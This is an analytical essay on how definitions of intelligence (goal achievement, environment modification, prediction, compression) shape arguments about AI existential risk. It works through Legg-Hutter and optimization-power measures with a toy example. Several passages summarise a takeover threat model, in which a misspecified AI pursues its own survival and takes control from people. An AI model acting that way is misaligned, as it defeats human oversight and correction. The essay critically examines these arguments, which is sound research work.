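# Whether defining intelligence by its effects on the environment biases alignment threat models

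## What a definition of intelligence does in an argument about AI risk

Many researchers think that sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence could do enormous harm, even cause human extinction. In arguing for this, they nearly always use the word "intelligence", or a stand-in such as "capability", but they define it differently. Some consider a system intelligent to the extent that it achieves goals or changes the world around it. Others look at how well it predicts, how briefly it can describe what it has observed, or how quickly it learns. The choice matters because influence over the world is also what would make a system dangerous. Anyone who defines intelligence by that influence may come to expect intelligent machines to be dangerous more because of the definition than because of the machines themselves. To what extent does this happen, and how much of the case for danger would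 remain under a different definition?

### Systems, environments and threat models

Formal work on intelligent machines usually models a system interacting with its environment in a loop. The system receives an observation, chooses an action that may change the environment, and then receives the next observation. Often the observation comes with a reward, a number that scores how well things are going by a standard the designer chose. The environment is everything outside the system's decision procedure that its actions may affect and its observations come from. It therefore includes users, other computers and, in some cases, the hardware the system runs on.

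A chess program fits the loop because it observes a position, plays a move and receives a reward when the game ends. A weather model fits too. Its action is to issue a forecast, which affects its reward but not tomorrow's rain. Its environment is therefore passive, meaning that later states do not depend on what the system does. A system modifies its environment when things go differently than they would have without it.

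A threat model is an account of the steps by which an AI system could come to cause serious harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes two main routes to extinction in the literature, one through accidents and misuse and one through systems whose goals conflict with human interests. In the second route, roughly, developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks, as people do, but fail to specify its objective correctly. The system then pursues means that serve almost any objective, such as its own survival (the thesis of instrumental convergence), and its abilities outgrow human ones, perhaps very fast. The steps about AGI and growing abilities refer to intelligence explicitly. The step about survival also assumes it, since only a system that can work out means to an end will find that survival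 is one of them. What would count as evidence for any of these steps depends on what "intelligence" means in that step.

### Five definitions

Five accounts of intelligence matter most for these arguments:

- Goal achievement: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.
- Environment modification: the ability to change what happens from what would have happened otherwise.
- Prediction: the ability to foresee what will happen, or what the next observation will be.
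- Compression: the ability to find short descriptions of what one has observed.
- Skill-acquisition efficiency: how much new skill a system gains for the experience and built-in knowledge it uses.

The accounts overlap in practice. *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, a chapter of an online book about AI, begins with goal achievement, in a wording it credits to the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It ends with "efficient cross-domain optimization", which it describes as what lets an agent steer the future, so the emphasis shifts toward changing the world. Chen (2026) moves the predictive account in the same direction. *On the universal definition of intelligence* compares six definitions and finds the predictive one the most promising, but objects that it doesn't explain how predictions connect with behavior and benefit. Chen therefore adds the ability to benefit from one's predictions,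 which brings back much of the goal-achievement account. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) applies the compression account in a puzzle-solving program that looks for the shortest program able to reproduce its data. The last account comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes his 2019 wording, then faults it because Chollet grants even human cognition only limited generality.

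*Playing Taboo* also retells an exchange that shows how natural it is to think of intelligence in terms of its effects. On a panel, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that no machine could be intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, lost patience and asked whether a program would be intelligent if it rewrote itself, built its own nanotechnology, flew to Alpha Centauri and enclosed a star in a Dyson sphere. It is hard to answer no, and everything on the list except the self-rewriting is a change to the outside world. But defining intelligence as environment modification treats such effects as intelligence itself, when they could instead be excellent evidence of it, much as a fever is good evidence of an infection.

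### Useful definitions and true ones

None of the five definitions is correct in the way that 79 is the correct atomic number for gold. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same difficulty with "probability" in 1950. He called the task explication, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as replacing a more or less inexact concept with an exact one. Carnap held that because the old concept is inexact, it makes no good sense to ask whether the replacement is right or wrong, only whether it is satisfactory and more so than its rivals.

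Carnap gave four criteria for replacing an old concept with a new one. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to take its place in most uses. It should be exact, and it should be fruitful, meaning that it helps people state general laws or theorems. It should also be simple, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, simplicity only decides between candidates that do well on the other three criteria. Chen gives an example of a definition that fails on similarity. The time a person needs to run 100 meters is exact, simple and easy to test, but nobody would accept it as a measure of intelligence. The new concept can still differ considerably from the old one. "Fish" in everyday speech once included whales and seals, and zoologists excluded them because the narrower concept was more fruitful.

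Carnap concluded that scholars arguing over probability had two different concepts in mind: the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event. Each side criticized the other for failing to define something the other had never set out to define. People who disagree about how to define intelligence may well have different concepts in mind too.

How fruitful a definition is depends on its purpose, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) makes this point about AGI. A definition used to settle public disputes over whether AGI has arrived must lead independent judges to the same answer. Forecasters need a definition they can tie to measurable trends. A definition that triggers protective measures should err on the early side and tolerate false alarms. Threat modelers can reasonably define "intelligence" so that it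 picks out dangerous systems, if the purpose is to watch for them, but they cannot then cite the danger of intelligent systems as a discovery.

### One set of systems, several verdicts

Aguilera Briones also shows how much the judgment of a system depends on the definition used. People often claim that AI systems already amount to AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and Aguilera Briones tests this claim against five families of definition, using published evidence from 2024 and 2025.

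| What the definition counts | Verdict on the systems of 2024–2025 |
|---|---|
| Output on cognitive tasks | AGI, if one accepts the choice of tasks |
| Replacement of human labor | Undecided without evidence of broad replacement |
| Place on a scale of depth and breadth (Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI") | "Emerging", below the level most people mean by AGI |
| Match with an adult's whole cognitive profile | Not AGI |
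| Efficiency in learning new skills | Not AGI |

The first and fourth rows are the most useful to compare because both can use the well-educated adult as their yardstick. Under the task-output reading, a system must outperform that adult on some set of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead requires it to match the adult across ten cognitive domains, on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with a marked weakness in long-term memory. The sixth position in the comparison sets no threshold.

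Aguilera Briones worked alone in selecting and scoring the definitions, so the finer gradings warrant some caution. The split in verdicts is more reliable because it is based mostly on results that other researchers had already published.

Some of those results are now badly out of date. The verdict on learning efficiency relied on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. The best competition entry scored 24% in 2025, and the winning entry scored 91.25% in 2026 (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). On ARC-AGI-3, where a system must work out the rules and aim of unfamiliar games by playing them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard test set-up and 99.9% under one that preserved its reasoning between requests. In the second set-up, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reports these ARC-AGI-3 figures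 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It still does not call Astra AGI because the games, unlike the world, are small, deterministic and closed-ended.

So the scores changed greatly within a year, but the verdict under that definition stayed the same. Others reached the opposite verdict. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) had answered yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, seven months before Astra's release. In September, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of AGI as having arrived, but the AGI Society points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither gave a definition or a test.

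### Three ways a definition can bias a threat model

A dispute over a label does no harm by itself, but a definition of intelligence biases an argument about AI risk when it is used in place of evidence. This can happen in three ways.

A definition of intelligence can build in an argument's conclusion. If intelligence is defined as the capacity to change the world on a large scale, then highly intelligent machines have that capacity by definition, whatever the facts about machines. Real cases are less blatant. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues, from an evolutionary thesis about intelligent species, that even a well-aligned superintelligence might endanger everyone. Its reason is that general intelligence structurally involves the capacity to manipulate the environment beyond the ability to predict the consequences. As a claim about what has happened to intelligent species, this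 needs evidence and could turn out false. But if it is part of what "general intelligence" means, the danger follows at once, and the definition excludes systems that predict superbly but manipulate nothing before anyone has examined them.

Another is the shift of sense, in which two premises use the word differently but the conclusion follows only if they use it the same way. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised this objection in 2021 to the standard argument for existential risk. One premise concerns the coming of superintelligent AI, and the other holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon thought that the first was about general intelligence and the second about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to given ends. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021)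 replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. That would remove the inconsistency, but any evidence for the coming of superintelligence would then have to be evidence about instrumental intelligence in particular.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) finds a related looseness in the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He lists improving one's own intelligence both among the "superpowers" of an advanced system and among the things such a system would want. The first is an ability and the second is a propensity, or something a system tends to do. Using one word for both makes it easy to move from claiming that a system could improve itself to claiming that it would. The paper proposes discussing performance on specific tasks instead, because the limits on a system's growth can then be described more exactly.

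Selection is harder to spot, because every step of an argument may be sound while the argument leaves out something nobody thought to consider. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, observe that definitions of AGI contain judgments about what is valuable. OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work, and other definitions leave out physical tasks. They argue that these choices influence which systems people build and what they research. Their concern is the values behind AI development, but their reasoning also applies to threat models. If intelligence means doing most human jobs, then a forecast of when it will arrive gives no warning of a system that is useless at most jobs but very good at one dangerous thing. A definition by effects directs attention to systems that act, and perhaps away from a forecasting system whose confident errors mislead a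 government. Defining intelligence by prediction instead makes it easy to overlook crude systems that control a great deal despite understanding very little.

### The replacement test

*Playing Taboo* proposes settling disputes over words with a rule from a party game, in which players must describe a thing without using its obvious names. For example, two people might disagree about whether a tree makes a sound if it falls with nobody near. If they can't use the word "sound", their disagreement disappears, because one is talking about vibrations in the air and the other about an experience in somebody's head.

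Threat models can be tested the same way, by replacing "intelligence" in an argument with each of the five definitions in turn and asking what evidence still supports each premise. For example, an argument might have two premises: AI systems will become more intelligent than any human, and a system more intelligent than any human could take control away from people. If intelligence means prediction, forecasting records can provide evidence about the first premise. The second needs more support, because a system that predicts better than anyone may have no means of acting on its predictions and no tendency to try. If intelligence means modifying the environment, the second premise is close to a truism, but the first becomes the strong claim that AI systems will be able to change the world more than any human can, for which a high exam score is weak evidence.

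If a premise cannot be false under some definition of intelligence, that is a sign that the definition has the conclusion built in. If each premise has support, but no single definition supports them all, the argument depends on a shift in the meaning of "intelligence". Selection is harder to detect, because one has to check which systems each definition would leave out of consideration. Some arguments have no definition of intelligence to replace. Aguilera Briones notes that research on deceptive behavior or dangerous capabilities can proceed without deciding whether any system counts as AGI. A threat model that names the specific abilities it relies on doesn't need such a definition either.

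### Two systems and a machine

A toy example makes the definitions easier to compare. A machine ends each day in one of eight settings, all equally likely if nobody interferes. It has a gauge that gives partial information about the coming setting and a dial that can determine it.

System F reads the gauge every day but never touches the dial. It assigns 90% probability to its top guess, which is right 90% of the time.

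System S ignores the gauge. Every day it turns the dial to setting 8, and the machine ends the day in setting 8.

In the loop, F uses its observations, and its only action is to announce a forecast, which doesn't change the machine. S uses no observations, and its action completely determines the machine's state. The description doesn't specify a reward. The owner might want to know the setting in advance, or want setting 8, or want any setting except 8. The description also covers only what F does, so it leaves open whether F could work the dial if something led it to try.

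Most people would probably say F is more intelligent than S, because F has evidently learned something about how the machine behaves, whereas a weight hung from the dial could do everything S does. But only S affects the machine, and if setting 8 were the harmful one, the machine's owner would have to worry about S rather than F.

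## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

The definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals has an exact mathematical version, so one can check how much it has to do with changing the world. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists, had in common. The shared features were an individual dealing with an environment, an objective at which the individual can succeed or fail, and enough uncertainty to make learning necessary. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...", where an agent is any system that acts. They had used nearly the same words in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005).

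### The formula

Legg and Hutter turned this sentence into a score, which they call universal intelligence and write with the Greek letter upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent. It is a rule that takes everything the agent has observed, done and received so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
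- E is the set of all environments whose rule a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a "reference machine", an idealized general-purpose computer that someone has to choose.
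- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. A 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024, and an 11-bit description gives half of that.

The formula has no separate symbol for the goal because the environment's rewards define it. Chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are therefore two different environments.

Simple environments get more weight for two reasons. E contains infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter also want the score to favor agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Their example is a test question asking for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers, and its next value is 58. An agent that assumes simplicity will sometimes be wrong, but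 it will do better on average if simple environments get more weight. The weight halves with each additional bit because a bit has two possible values.

Legg and Hutter use the formula to rank a few agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score, since chess is a single environment with a small weight and the machine is useless in the others. A program scores higher if it just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier and that no computer could run. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

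### Goals that need no intervention

The formula does not require an agent to change anything. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) lets the rewards in a passive environment, such as the weather model's, depend on the agent's actions in any way. Sequence prediction is a special case in which each reward depends only on the agent's latest action and the observation that follows it. In one of Legg's examples, the agent has to give successive digits of pi. A correct digit earns the full reward and a wrong one earns less the further off it is, but the agent's answers do not affect the digits.

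Legg and Hutter's measure includes passive environments in E as long as their rewards have a bounded sum, and it weights them by the same rule as all the others. Their first example of an agent and its environment is passive. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins the coins if the guess is right.

Whether a task is passive can depend on who is doing it. Legg gives predicting the stock market as an example of a passive problem, assuming the predictor isn't rich enough to move prices.

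Legg and Hutter still think that purely passive tests are inadequate. They criticize the C-test, in which the subject gives the next letter in series such as a, d, g, j, because the subject never interacts with anything. Succeeding in the real world, they write, takes more than being "an insightful spectator". Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, explain that a passive test measures how well an agent predicts, whereas an active environment also requires the agent to plan how to use its predictions.

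Acting also makes learning harder. Legg describes an environment with many buttons, only one of which gives a reward. With 1,024 buttons, 10 bits are enough to specify the right one, but an agent that doesn't know which it is has to try them one by one, pressing about 500 wrong buttons on average. In sequence prediction, the right answer appears after every guess, and an ideal predictor's total error grows only in proportion to the number of bits needed to specify the sequence. These are good reasons to include active environments in a test of intelligence, but they don't show that competence in passive ones falls short of intelligence.

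Legg and Hutter also make the stronger claim that if an agent had no goal, or no desire to use its intelligence in a way that affects its environment, its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. Under their own formula, this is true only if "affecting the environment" includes earning a reward for a correct guess. A good forecaster may change nothing that it forecasts, but anyone who keeps a record of its forecasts can still see how good they are.

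### The forecaster and the dial-turner

The effect of intervention on the score depends on the weights. Consider again system F, which reads the gauge and forecasts the machine's setting with 90% accuracy, and system S, which always turns the dial to 8. Suppose only two environments count.

In environment A, the dial works, and the system earns a reward of 1 whenever the machine ends the day in setting 8. S always earns the reward. F leaves the dial alone, so it earns the reward only on the one day in eight when the machine happens to end in setting 8.

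In environment B, the dial is disconnected and the system earns 1 for naming the setting correctly. If turning the dial to 8 counts as naming 8, S is right one day in eight. F is right on 90% of days.

| | F | S |
|---|---|---|
| Environment A (the dial works, setting 8 pays) | 0.125 | 1 |
| Environment B (the dial is dead, a correct guess pays) | 0.9 | 0.125 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.51 | 0.56 |
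| Average with B weighted twice as heavily as A | 0.64 | 0.42 |

S ranks as more intelligent than F when A and B have equal weight, but F ranks higher once B has about 13% more weight than A. Under Legg and Hutter's rule, B has twice the weight of A if B's shortest description is one bit shorter than A's, which is enough to put F ahead.

Intervening doesn't in itself raise a system's score under the formula, either. In a third environment, where the dial works and every setting except 8 gives a reward, F would score 0.875 by leaving the machine alone, and S would score 0. A system that could learn from its rewards which environment it was in would beat both F and S overall, because it would turn the dial where that helped and read the gauge where it didn't.

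It is hard to say whether active or passive environments weigh more in the full sum. An environment that ignores the agent's actions may be shorter to describe, but there are many more ways to respond to an action than to ignore it. The weights come from program length, and Legg and Hutter did not choose them to make intervention count for more or less. Their measure differs in this way from optimization power, which depends on how improbable an outcome would have been by default.

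### Bodies, money and "cognitive" tasks

In the formula, the agent is only a rule for choosing actions. Its arms and its bank balance are part of the environment. If the same rule controls a strong body and then a weak one, it is one agent in two environments, with one score. The informal definition doesn't mention this distinction, so readers naturally take "an agent" to be a whole person or machine, perhaps with everything it owns.

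The forum post *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* objects that a billion dollars would greatly increase a person's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but would not make the person more intelligent in the usual sense. One participant replied that the money is a fact about the state of the world, and that an agent brings only its reasoning ability to every environment.

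The author still objected that a billion dollars would have helped nearly anyone, in any job or country, between 1900 and 2020, which is a wide range of situations by ordinary standards. Knowing when American presidents were born and died helps in fewer situations, yet people usually count factual knowledge as part of intelligence. Charisma and physical strength also seem to belong to a person as much as intelligence does, since all three depend on the body. The other participant answered that the formula evaluates algorithms. An algorithm could be charismatic, because social skills can be built into it, but it makes no sense to call it physically strong.

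The author eventually accepted that the definition works under the assumptions of Legg and Hutter's full paper, but pointed out that they had also published it without those assumptions. That seems right. It also means that someone arguing about AI risk cannot use the formula to define intelligence and then assume that an intelligent system has money, followers or control of machinery. Whether a system can acquire these depends on its environment.

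The line between agent and environment is harder to draw for a real AI system, because its decision procedure runs on hardware in the world it acts on. If the system buys more processors and then chooses its actions better, a change in its environment has made it a different and perhaps more intelligent agent.

One way to repair the informal definition is to add the word "cognitive", so that intelligence becomes the ability to do well on a wide range of cognitive tasks. This stays close to the formula, since an environment together with its rewards amounts to a task, and it stops physical strength and wealth from counting as intelligence. But it still includes the ability to change the environment, because tasks like talking someone into handing over their savings are cognitive by most standards.

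Even with this repair, the definition depends only on results, so more intelligence can never be a disadvantage on average. People might trust a simple agent more than a clever one because they can see that it is unable to deceive them. In everyday language, the simple agent would be less intelligent but better off. If this happened in enough environments, the simple agent would count as more intelligent under the definition. The claim that more intelligent systems achieve their goals more often is therefore true by definition as an average over all environments, but it could still be false on Earth.

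### Means-end reasoning and efficiency

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which he considers the most relevant concept for working out what different kinds of systems would do. He deliberately leaves out whether the agent's goals are sensible. To illustrate, he borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. Even if this indifference is irrational, the man could be excellent at finding means to his ends, and Bostrom would then call him highly intelligent. This fits Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the premise already mentioned that intelligence and goals can vary independently.

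Under Bostrom's definition, gaining a billion dollars or being locked in a cell doesn't change a person's intelligence. F has shown one of the three skills and S has shown none, so we can rank F higher without weighting the skills. But the definition isn't neutral about intervention, because planning and means-end reasoning are mostly about what to do. A system that is highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense would know how to intervene, even if it never did.

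In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis. He thinks "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence", but he keeps the established term. He cares about whether an agent can achieve its goals in general situations, regardless of how it works inside. He accounts for differences in bodies by allowing the tasks to be limited to those an agent could do over the internet. "Efficiency" also suggests making good use of limited resources, which Legg and Hutter deliberately leave out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would think it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

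Like Legg and Hutter, Armstrong looks at results, but he judges an agent by its own goals, while they judge it by the rewards it receives from its environment. He therefore needs a way to identify an agent's goals, and his informal criterion is that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, if an agent ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, making ice cream is presumably one of its goals.

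S easily meets this criterion, since the machine ends in setting 8 whatever it would have done otherwise, but a weight hung from the dial would meet it too. F also produces a fairly constant outcome, a correct forecast, but someone watching only the machine would never notice it. The criterion therefore makes goals of changing things easier to detect than goals of being accurate.

### Calculating the score

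No algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply by distinguishing a definition from a test, using randomness as a comparison. No finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random, and if mathematicians defined randomness as passing certain checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter think it better to define the concept cleanly and accept that tests will only approximate it.

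Others have built such approximations. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use a measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, which makes complexity computable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turns the definition into a working test by using random programs, generated on a simple reference machine, as environments. The reply therefore seems adequate, although it shows only that people can estimate the score, not that the score measures the right thing.

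There is another reason to doubt the weights. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in those with 100 bits or fewer. Success in one particular complex environment, such as Earth, would then hardly affect the score.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly argues that agents that start out knowing a lot about Earth would do better on Earth than AIXI, and that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car that AIXI controlled. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe respond by giving complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter do. Under the original weights, a high score is only indirect evidence of what a system could do in the actual world, and a low score offers little reassurance about risk. Deep Blue scores very low but still beats nearly everyone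 at chess, and another system could be just as specialized in something dangerous.

### Dependence on the reference machine

How long a program must be depends on the machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter knew that a different reference machine could change how agents compare, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect can be. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* describes a set of weights that puts 99.9% on one environment, where the first action decides whether the agent gets full reward forever or nothing. Every agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999, and every other scores below 0.001.

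More generally, for any rule of behavior that a computer could follow, they put most of the weight on an environment that acts normally while the agent follows the rule but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. An agent following the rule can then score arbitrarily close to the maximum, even if the rule is "do nothing". Conversely, a version of AIXI built for one reference machine can score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective.

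The choice of reference machine matters less for prediction. When an ideal predictor of this kind forecasts a fixed computable sequence, changing the reference machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant, though the constant can be large. The predictor sees the next item whatever it guessed, so the evidence eventually corrects its initial bias. An agent, however, sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. If it starts out convinced that breaking a rule would be disastrous, it may never break the rule and so never learn that it was wrong.

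Leike and Hutter show that a strong initial belief can spoil AIXI's performance even at a prediction task. AIXI might start out strongly believing that it will lose all future reward unless it follows a rule that gets only a third of its guesses right. It would then keep following the rule, although tossing a coin would get half of them right. Its mistake is about what its own actions would cause. On this point, the definition by goals is less stable than one by prediction because it includes intervention.

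The usual reply is to require a natural reference machine. Leike and Hutter call the machines behind their worst cases unnatural, but they report that attempts to say which machines are natural have failed. Legg and Veness offer some practical reassurance. The first and only reference machine they tried gave sensible results, and minor modifications to it made no qualitative difference, though they admit that this is a single data point.

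### Agents with other goals

Since the rewards come from the environment, an agent that wants something else can score low however capable it is. Leike and Hutter describe an extreme case, an agent that tries to receive as little reward as possible. It has the lowest score of any agent but is exactly as hard to build as AIXI, because replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns one into the other. Legg and Hutter briefly allow for such agents when they say that an agent acting at random would score lowest, at least among those "not actively trying to perform badly".

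One defense of the formula is that it measures how well an agent adopts whatever goal its rewards convey, and that an agent with a fixed goal of its own lacks this ability. This is reasonable for engineers who want a machine they can direct, but less helpful for threat models in which developers fail to specify a system's objective correctly. Such a system may pursue something other than the reward, and unless it had some reason to earn the reward anyway, it could score low while being very good at achieving its own goal.

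Armstrong's definition avoids this by judging the agent according to its own goals, but he admits that determining whether something has goals at all is very tricky. The definition can also make success too easy. If the weight on the dial has setting 8 as its goal, it achieves that goal every day. Armstrong addresses this by requiring success in varied and general situations, which the weight would not achieve because it would fail as soon as somebody disconnected the dial.

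## Intelligence as the ability to change the environment

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence counts a change to the world only if some environment rewards it. Other measures quantify the change itself. Optimization power measures how improbably good an outcome is by the system's own standards, and empowerment measures how much a system's actions could change what it later observes. Both are expressed in bits, so they are easy to apply to the machine with the gauge and the dial.

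### Optimization power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, expects a powerful intelligence to steer the world toward outcomes that rank high in its own preferences. He proposes measuring how small a target it hits. This takes a ranking of the possible outcomes, from the system's point of view, and a default probability for each, meaning its probability if nothing were optimizing. The score is then

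OP = −log₂ (default probability of an outcome at least as good as the actual one)

An outcome scores 2 bits if chance alone would do at least as well one time in four, and about 20 bits if chance would do so one time in a million. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because real optimization produces such improbable outcomes. Someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

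Suppose system S prefers higher settings, so 8 is best. By default, the machine reaches setting 8 one day in eight. S gets it there every day and scores 3 bits.

F only forecasts, so the machine ends up in each setting equally often. A day that ends in setting 8 still scores 3 bits. Setting 7 scores 2 bits, because two of the eight settings are at least as good, and the scores keep falling to 0 for setting 1. The average is about 1.09 bits. It would be the same if F guessed at random or weren't there, so it doesn't measure F's forecasting skill.

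An untouched machine gets a positive score because lucky outcomes raise the score and unlucky ones never lower it. As MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) point out in *Optimisation Measures*, the average score is zero only if the worst outcome is certain. It is therefore more useful to compare S and F with the default score, to which S adds about 1.91 bits and F adds none.

A defender of the measure could answer that F should be judged by its own preferences, and that F prefers to be right. If F's announcement counts as part of the outcome, and a random announcement is the default, a correct forecast scores 3 bits and a wrong one scores 0. F is right on 90% of days, so it averages 2.7 bits. This score does reflect F's skill, but a system that turned the dial to 8 and announced "8" would be right every day and score 3 bits. The measure would rank that system above F at forecasting, although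 it had only made its own forecast come true.

An observer also has to infer a system's preferences. Any sequence of coin flips looks like a great success if we suppose that somebody wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky's answer is to attribute a goal to a system only when doing so shortens the description of what happens. Attributing a goal to a coin that always lands heads doesn't do this, because "it always lands heads" already covers everything. The same seems true of S, since "it always turns the dial to 8" is as short as "it wants setting 8" and predicts more. So S has 3 bits of optimization power if we treat it as an optimizer, but by Yudkowsky's own standard we have little reason to.

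### Efficiency and breadth

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as optimization power alone. The economist Robin Hanson commented on his post that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, and asked what distinguished them from intelligence. The definition is meant to make that distinction. "Efficient" means dividing the optimization power by the resources used, and "cross-domain" means that the system can optimize in many different kinds of situation.

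*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), also by Yudkowsky, explains why a measure of intelligence has to account for resources. Natural selection has produced astonishing things, but it took 3.85 billion years. He thinks human engineers with as much time and as many experiments would do overwhelmingly better. A measure that ignored resources could make natural selection look as intelligent as the engineers.

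Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources makes little sense. He preferred what economists call a production function, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of its inputs and features. One can then ask how much the output would rise with a little more of one input. Yudkowsky conceded that his division was "handwaving". If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing steps and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratio is the same, but the second mind may be much better designed. He suggested he might have to settle for a partial ranking, in which one system beats another if it does better with the same resources.

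Dividing by resources makes the problem worse on the toy machine. A weight hung from the dial scores the same 3 bits as S while using almost no resources, so its efficiency is very high. F must use memory and computation to learn what the gauge means, but it scores only the 1.09 bits that the machine would have scored anyway, so its efficiency falls as it uses more resources to understand the machine.

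The term "cross-domain" keeps the weight from counting as highly intelligent, since it works on only one dial. The term may also allow F to count as intelligent after all. Yudkowsky doesn't want the definition to give a high score to anything that couldn't build a wooden wagon "even if it wanted to, and had hands". That condition concerns what a system could do if it had a motive and a body, and F might do very well under it. But optimization power, as he defines it, measures only actual outcomes.

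Bits of improbability don't track difficulty well either. One commenter on *Economic Definition* compared two tasks that each require outputting 10 million binary digits. In the first, no two neighboring digits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can do it. In the second, the digits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Vastly more strings qualify, so success scores less, but the task is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for somebody trying strings at random and learning only whether each had succeeded. People find it easy because they see the short program at once. In his view, impressiveness is a more complicated notion that has to be built out of optimization power. This is a fair defense of the measure as a basic quantity, but in making it he concedes that the number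 of bits is a poor measure of how much thinking a result took.

### What would have happened anyway

The score depends on the default probabilities, which describe what would happen without S, so the same system can get very different scores. If a spring already returned the dial to 8 every night, S would behave exactly as before but score 0 bits. If a rival would otherwise have turned the dial to 1, the default probability of setting 8 would be zero and S's score would be infinite.

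The discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an earlier post in MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's series, was largely about this. One commenter imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world by the agent's standards and one that delivers a taco. The buttons are about equally hard to press, but pressing the first scores far higher. The commenter also noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. One can account for this by giving tacos a lower default probability in the desert, but then somebody has to work out the right probabilities, which the commenter thought was essentially the entire problem.

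Another participant worried that the measure depends on the observer's knowledge. Someone who understood a system completely would never be surprised by what it achieved, so it would not look like an optimizer to them. The reply was that the measure uses how surprising the outcome would be if no optimizer were present, whatever the observer actually believes. That answers the objection as stated, but the observer must still imagine the world without the optimizer, and there may be many reasonable ways to do that for an AI system that runs inside a company and influences its staff.

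A high score isn't always good evidence of an optimizer. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a situation where any optimizer would score at least 100 bits. A score of 10 bits would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce a score that high only once in 1,024 tries.

### Outcomes of unequal value

Optimization power is based on how outcomes rank, so it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, an action that guarantees the middle one has an expected value of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives the best or the worst outcome with equal chances has an expected value of 2 but averages 0.79 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use this case to show that optimization power can favor the action with the lower expected value.

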